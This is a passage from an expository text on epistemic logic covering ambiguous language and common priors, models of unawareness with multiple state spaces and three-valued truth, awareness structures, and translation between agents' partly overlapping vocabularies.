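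Under outermost scope, agent 2 does not suspect that "red" is ambiguous, yet oddly uses agent 1's real partition, which depends on what agent 1 means by "red". Halpern and Kets therefore also consider a version in which a formula describes each agent's information, and the other agents work out that agent's cell by interpreting the formula in their own way. At $a$, agent 2 would then think that agent 1, having seen a "red" car, has the cell $\{a\}$. At $b$ the method fails, because agent 1's information is still "red" but agent 2 can see that the car is not red. Halpern and Kets exclude such cases by requiring each state to belong to the cell that the other agents work out for it.

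### The same information, different beliefs

The agreement theorem depends on the common prior assumption. Aumann defended this assumption by arguing that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Halpern and Kets (2014) argue in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* that this defence fails if the information is ambiguous.

In the example, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are equally likely beforehand and that the actual state is $a$. Both agents see a red car. Agent 2 rules out $b$ and assigns probability 1 to $a$. Agent 1 can't rule out either state and assigns probability 1/2 to $a$. They disagree about which state is actual, and we can state that question without using the word "red".

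In Halpern and Kets's example, a car's colour has a wavelength of 400, 403 or 405 nanometres. Player 1 uses "burgundy" for wavelengths from 399 to 404, and player 2 uses it for those from 401 to 406. If the wavelength is 403, both see a burgundy car. Player 1 concludes that the wavelength is 400 or 403, and therefore below 404. Player 2 concludes that it is 403 or 405, and gives a probability of 1/2 to its being below 404. Investors could disagree about future interest rates in the same way after a central bank announces that the economy is "burgeoning".

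Halpern and Kets call a signal *shared* if everyone believes that everyone has received it, and *public* if this is common belief. Without ambiguity, a shared signal is enough for the agents to assign the same probability to every event. This is because the states where agent 2 has received the signal form agent 2's cell. If agent 1 is certain that agent 2 has received it, then agent 1's cell lies inside agent 2's, apart from any states with probability zero. The same holds in reverse, so the two cells are equal except for such states.

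This argument fails under ambiguity. Let $p$ mean "both agents have seen a red car", with the same two events as before. At $a$, each agent knows $p$ as that agent interprets it, so the signal is shared. But agent 1 is certain only that agent 2 has seen a car that agent 1 would call red, which does not imply that agent 1's cell lies inside $\{a\}$.

The exception is a public signal, because common belief requires agent 1 to believe that agent 2 believes $p$, in agent 2's sense, which places agent 1's cell inside agent 2's. Halpern and Kets prove that agents with a common prior who receive the same signal end up with the same probabilities exactly when the signal is public. The signal in the example is not public, since $K_1K_2p$ is false at $a$ under innermost scope. They also prove that every shared signal is public when there is no ambiguity.

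Agents can even agree to disagree about a sentence. If we change the example so that neither agent can tell $a$ from $b$, agent 1 gives $p$ probability 1, agent 2 gives it 1/2, and both facts are common knowledge. This does not contradict Aumann's theorem, which is about agents' probabilities for a single event. The two agents give every event the same probability, but each interprets $p$ as a different event.

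Ambiguity can't explain every disagreement that different priors can. Halpern and Kets show this with three agents, two states, and a letter $p$ that everyone reads the same way and that is true at one of the states. Agent 1 knows the state. Agents 2 and 3 have no information about it and give $p$ probabilities of 2/3 and 3/4 respectively. A common prior with ambiguous language can't reproduce these beliefs. Agents 2 and 3 are both certain that $p$ is true exactly when agent 1 believes it, and under innermost scope "agent 1 believes $p$" corresponds to the same event for everyone, so the common prior would have to give this event a probability of both 2/3 and 3/4. Halpern and Kets see this limit as an advantage, because an explanation that could fit any set of beliefs would be uninformative.

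### Removing ambiguity by adding letters

We can turn an ambiguous structure into an ordinary one, with a single interpretation, without changing its states or partitions. We replace each letter $p$ with a letter $(p,i)$ for every agent $i$, meaning "$p$ as agent $i$ reads it", and let its event be $V_i(p)$. The translation of a formula depends on the speaker and the scope rule. When agent 1 says $K_2p$, the translation is $K_2(p,1)$ under outermost scope and $K_2(p,2)$ under innermost scope. Halpern and Kets prove that a formula is true at a state according to an agent exactly when its translation is true at the same state of the ordinary structure.

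Common knowledge under innermost scope needs some care. The translation of "$p$ is common knowledge between agents 1 and 2" is

$$C_{\{1,2\}}(K_1(p,1) \wedge K_2(p,2))$$

The simpler formula $C_{\{1,2\}}(p,1)$ would be wrong, since it requires agent 2 to know $p$ in agent 1's sense.

Formulas with the new letters can also describe the ambiguity. In the example with the red car, the formula $(p,1) \Leftrightarrow (p,2)$ is true only at $a$. At $a$, agent 2 therefore knows that the agents agree on whether the car is red, but agent 1 doesn't.

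Halpern and Kets also prove that, in the original language without the new letters, the same formulas about belief are valid whether or not we allow ambiguity, so no axiom can distinguish the two cases. For outermost scope, this holds because everything that is true according to agent $i$ is also true in an ordinary structure where everyone uses $V_i$. For innermost scope, they make one copy of the states for each agent. The letters have agent $j$'s meanings in copy $j$, and each agent gives probability zero to all copies except their own.

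This second construction makes agents certain of things that are false, so it suits belief but not knowledge. If $K_j$ means knowledge based on partitions, the result fails for innermost scope, because $K_1p \Rightarrow p$ is valid in ordinary structures but is false at $b$ according to agent 2. The result also fails for belief under innermost scope if the agents must have a common prior, as we would expect from the case where they agree to disagree about $p$.

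Halpern and Kets argue that ambiguity is worth modeling even if we can always remove it, because an ambiguous structure can describe a situation as the agents see it. Someone who has never suspected that "red" is ambiguous has no use for a letter that means "red as agent 2 reads it". However, their structures cannot represent an agent who is unsure what a word means, because each agent has one definite reading of each letter.

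### Why unawareness is hard to model with events

The second assumption, that every letter has a truth value at every state, causes trouble when an agent lacks a concept. A firm's owner who wonders whether it will be sued doesn't know the answer, but knows that they don't know. If a lawsuit has never occurred to the owner, they also don't know that they don't know. No partition allows this, because partitions imply negative introspection.

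Dropping partitions is not enough to solve the problem. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, consider an operator $\mathbf{U}$ that turns an event $E$ into the event that the agent is unaware of $E$. Four conditions seem reasonable:

- Plausibility: $\mathbf{U}(E) \subseteq \neg\mathbf{K}(E) \cap \neg\mathbf{K}(\neg\mathbf{K}(E))$. An agent who is unaware of $E$ does not know it, and does not know that they don't.
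- KU introspection: $\mathbf{K}(\mathbf{U}(E)) = \varnothing$. Nobody knows that they are unaware of some particular event.
- AU introspection: $\mathbf{U}(E) \subseteq \mathbf{U}(\mathbf{U}(E))$. An agent who is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Necessitation: $\mathbf{K}(S) = S$. The agent always knows the event that holds everywhere.

Together they rule out unawareness completely:

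$$\mathbf{U}(E) \subseteq \mathbf{U}(\mathbf{U}(E)) \subseteq \neg\mathbf{K}(\neg\mathbf{K}(\mathbf{U}(E))) = \neg\mathbf{K}(S) = \varnothing$$

The first step uses AU introspection, the second applies plausibility to the event $\mathbf{U}(E)$, and the last two use KU introspection and necessitation. Every operator that comes from a possibility relation satisfies necessitation, so no such relation can avoid this result. Replacing necessitation with monotonicity helps little, because the same steps show that an agent who is unaware of $E$ does not know $S$, and by monotonicity then knows no event.

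Some authors think the argument proves less than its title suggests. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke, 2023) argues that necessitation is the wrong condition for an agent who is unaware of something, and revises it so that unawareness is possible in a standard state space. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent two of them but may fail for the third. Necessitation looks harmless if $S$ is only a set, but doubtful if $S$ is the event of a sentence about lawsuits, such as "either there will be a lawsuit or there won't". The difficulty is that ordinary events don't record which concepts we need to describe them.

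### States with different vocabularies

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) represent missing information in the states themselves. They use several sets of states, called spaces, and the states in some spaces describe more than those in others. In one of their examples, the owner of a firm has thought of a possible lawsuit but not a possible innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit.

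Let $n$ mean that there is an innovation and $l$ that there is a lawsuit. A small version of the example needs nine states. A state such as $(n,\neg l)$ describes both matters, $(n)$ describes only the innovation, and the blank state $(\,)$ describes neither.

| Letters available | States | Owner considers possible | Buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| n and l | (n,l), (n,¬l), (¬n,l), (¬n,¬l) | (l), (¬l) | (n), (¬n) |
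| n only | (n), (¬n) | | (n), (¬n) |
| l only | (l), (¬l) | (l), (¬l) | |
| none | | | |

We can go from a richer space to a poorer one by crossing out letters, so that $(n,\neg l)$ becomes $(n)$ or $(\neg l)$. Heifetz and colleagues call this a projection. The states an agent considers possible must all lie in one space, either the current state's space or a poorer one. Further conditions ensure, for instance, that agents gain no knowledge when we cross out letters.

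An event consists of some states in a single space and every richer state that projects to one of them. The event that $n$ is true is $\{(n), (n,l), (n,\neg l)\}$. Its negation contains the states where $n$ is false, $\{(\neg n), (\neg n,l), (\neg n,\neg l)\}$. The remaining three states, $(l)$, $(\neg l)$ and $(\,)$, belong to neither event because nobody could express $n$ there, so the negation of the event is smaller than its complement.

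The definition of knowledge stays the same. Suppose the actual state is $(n,l)$. The owner considers $(l)$ and $(\neg l)$ possible, and so does not know whether there is a lawsuit. "The owner does not know $l$" is true at both states, so the owner knows that they don't know $l$. The owner also does not know $n$, but does not know that they don't know it, because "the owner does not know $n$" has no truth value at $(l)$ or $(\neg l)$. The owner is therefore unaware of the innovation.

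The buyer knows that the owner is unaware of $n$, because the owner is unaware of it at both states the buyer considers possible, $(n)$ and $(\neg n)$. The buyer is aware only of a possible gain and the owner only of a possible loss, so both may be glad to trade. Heifetz and colleagues use the example to show that differences in awareness can lead rational agents to engage in speculative trade, which well-known theorems rule out when everyone is aware of everything.

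All four of the earlier conditions, including necessitation, have counterparts in this model. The argument against unawareness fails because of the new negation. At no state does the owner know that they are unaware of $n$, but "the owner does not know that they are unaware of $n$" is true at only six of the nine states, those where we can express $n$. We can therefore no longer replace $\neg\mathbf{K}(\mathbf{U}(E))$ with $S$.

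### Truth clauses with a third value

The same model has a version with formulas, in which a letter can be true, false or undefined at a state. Halpern and Rêgo write these values as 1, 0 and 1/2. A letter is undefined exactly when the state's vocabulary does not include it. For longer formulas the clauses are:

- $\neg\varphi$ is true where $\varphi$ is false, false where $\varphi$ is true, and undefined where $\varphi$ is undefined.
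- $\varphi \wedge \psi$ is undefined where either part is undefined. Elsewhere it is true if both parts are true, and false otherwise.
- $K_i\varphi$ is undefined where $\varphi$ is undefined. Elsewhere it is true if $\varphi$ is true at every state that agent $i$ considers possible, and false otherwise.

Under the old clause for negation, "there is no innovation" would be true at $(l)$, where the question of innovation cannot arise. Under the clause for $K_i$, agent $i$ does not know $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is false or undefined at any state $i$ considers possible.

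By induction, a formula has a truth value at exactly the states whose vocabulary includes all its letters. This weakens logical omniscience. At $(n,l)$ the owner does not know $n \vee \neg n$, because that formula is undefined at the states the owner considers possible. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006), in *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness*, show that agents know every theorem they are aware of, and that they are aware of a formula exactly when they are aware of every letter in it.

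The formulas $p$ and $(p \wedge q) \vee (p \wedge \neg q)$ also no longer share an event, since the longer formula is undefined wherever $q$ is. An agent who lacks the concept $q$ can therefore know $p$ without knowing the longer formula. An agent who is aware of both letters still knows one formula exactly when they know the other, so the third truth value models missing concepts but not limited reasoning.

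### From one event to two

When the interpretation has gaps, the set of states where a formula is true may not determine the set where it is false. For example, $n \wedge \neg n$ and $l \wedge \neg l$ are both true nowhere, but the first is false at the six states where we can express $n$, and the second at the six where we can express $l$. Only four states are in both groups. If a formula's event were just the set of states where it is true, both formulas would have the empty event, and we could not work out the events of their negations from it.

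Heifetz and colleagues solve this by giving each space its own empty event, which stands for a contradiction in that space's vocabulary. This is enough, because the vocabulary of a non-empty event is already determined by the states in it with the smallest vocabulary. Halpern and Rêgo's more general solution assigns every formula a pair of disjoint sets $(E, E')$, where $E$ contains the states at which the formula is true and $E'$ those at which it is false. For a letter, this pair contains the same information as the three truth values.

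The operations on pairs follow the truth clauses. Negation turns $(E,E')$ into $(E',E)$. The conjunction of $(E,E')$ and $(F,F')$ is true on $E \cap F$ and false on

$$(E \cap F') \cup (E' \cap F) \cup (E' \cap F')$$

For knowledge, let $Q$ be the set of states at which agent $i$ considers only states in $E$ possible. Then $K_i\varphi$ is true on $Q \cap (E \cup E')$ and false on the rest of $E \cup E'$. Halpern and Rêgo prove that these operations give the correct pair for every formula. So truth values and events remain equivalent even when some formulas lack a truth value, provided that we replace each event with a pair.

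Heifetz and colleagues reach a similar result by assigning an event to each letter and constructing a canonical structure. Its states are the maximal consistent sets of formulas over each subset of the letters, including the empty set. In this structure, the event of $\neg\varphi$ is the negation, in their new sense, of the event of $\varphi$, and the rules for conjunction and knowledge take their usual form.

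### The comparison with awareness functions

Halpern and Rêgo show that the model with many spaces is nearly interchangeable with Fagin and Halpern's awareness structures, which list the formulas each agent is aware of. The correspondence requires that agents know what they are aware of, and that they are aware of a formula exactly when they are aware of every primitive proposition in it. The operator $K_i$ in the model with many spaces corresponds to *explicit* knowledge, $X_i$, in the awareness structure.

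The owner and the buyer need only four states in an awareness structure, one for each combination of $n$ and $l$, and neither agent can tell any of them apart. The owner is aware of the formulas whose only letter is $l$, and the buyer of those whose only letter is $n$. At $(n,l)$ the owner does not explicitly know $l$, and explicitly knows this. The owner also does not explicitly know $n$, but does not explicitly know that they don't know it. These are the same results as before. To convert the structure back, Halpern and Rêgo make a state for every pair of an old state and a set of letters, which gives sixteen. Merging the states that have the same description leaves the nine in the table.

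The translation preserves truth only at states where every letter in the formula has a value. Apart from trivial cases, no formula of the ordinary language is true at every state of every model with many spaces, because each is undefined at some state. Halpern and Rêgo therefore call a formula *weakly valid* if it is never false. They prove that the weakly valid formulas are exactly those that become valid in the corresponding awareness structures when we replace each $K_i$ with $X_i$.

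The three-valued logic includes a new kind of implication for studying formulas that are true everywhere. Under this implication, "if $p$ then $p$" is true even where $p$ is undefined. Adding the axiom that every formula is either true or false to the resulting system gives ordinary S5, so the two logics differ only in the third value.

Choosing between the approaches is partly a matter of convenience. The awareness structure is smaller here, and with other awareness functions it can also represent agents who fail to draw conclusions. Heifetz and colleagues wanted a model that economists could use without formulas, as they use Aumann's partitions. The general form of their model uses spaces that differ in expressive power instead of proposition letters. It partly answers Halpern's suggestion that events can't make such fine distinctions unless we reintroduce formulas.

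### Translating between agents' languages

In the model with many spaces, projections connect two vocabularies only if one includes the other. People's concepts can also partly overlap without either vocabulary including the other. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2026) give the example of two agents discussing the price of oil. Agent 1 thinks in steps of 10 dollars and agent 2 in steps of 100 yuan, or exactly 15 dollars. Agent 2 says that the price is between 500 and 700 yuan (75 to 105 dollars). Agent 1 cannot express this range.

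Guerdjikova and colleagues propose two approximations. The *inner translation* is the most general statement in agent 1's language that implies the original, here "between 80 and 100 dollars". The *outer translation* is the most specific statement in that language that the original implies, here "between 70 and 110 dollars". The inner translation resembles a knowledge operator. Someone who knew only which 10-dollar step the price falls in would know that agent 2's claim is true exactly when the price is between 80 and 100 dollars.

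Inner translation preserves "and" but not always "or". For example, the range from 400 to 500 yuan is 60 to 75 dollars, and its inner translation is 60 to 70 dollars. The range from 500 to 600 yuan is 75 to 90 dollars, and its inner translation is 80 to 90 dollars. Together the two ranges run from 60 to 90 dollars, which agent 1 can express exactly, but translating them separately loses the prices from 70 to 80 dollars. Outer translation preserves "or" but not always "and".

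The agents' common language consists of the statements that have exact translations, which in this example are those about steps of 30 dollars, or 200 yuan. These steps are the cells of the finest common coarsening of the two agents' divisions of the price range. A joint language that can express whatever either agent can needs the cells of the coarsest common refinement.

Guerdjikova and colleagues ask when both languages can describe one set of states, rather than assuming at the start that they do. They place three conditions on translation. First, each statement's inner translation must imply its outer one. Second, the translations in the two directions must fit together, meaning that a statement $\eta$ of agent 2 implies the inner translation of agent 1's statement $\lambda$ exactly when the outer translation of $\eta$ implies $\lambda$. Third, the translations must respect negation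 as far as the agents' awareness allows. The main theorem is that a translation meets these conditions if and only if there is a joint set of states in which both agents' statements correspond to events and the translations are the best approximations. The theorem assumes that each language has a best approximation from above and below for every set of its statements. It may be that neither agent can describe the joint set of states alone.

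The qualification about negation matters when one agent overlooks a possibility. Suppose agent 2 realizes that oil prices can be negative, as they briefly were early in the Covid pandemic, and agent 1 thinks this is impossible. Agent 2's claim "below 200 yuan" then includes negative prices. Its inner translation is "below 30 dollars", by which agent 1 means from 0 to 30. It has no outer translation, because nothing agent 1 can say covers negative prices. The claims "at least 200 yuan" and "at least 30 dollars" have the same event and translate each other exactly, but their negations don't, because only agent 2's negation includes negative prices.

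From agent 1's point of view, every statement is either true or false. In the joint set of states, however, agent 1's statements have no truth value at negative prices, so the event where a statement is true does not by itself determine where it is false. All of agent 1's statements lack a truth value at the same states, the ones agent 1 has overlooked, so once we know those states, we need only one event per statement instead of two.
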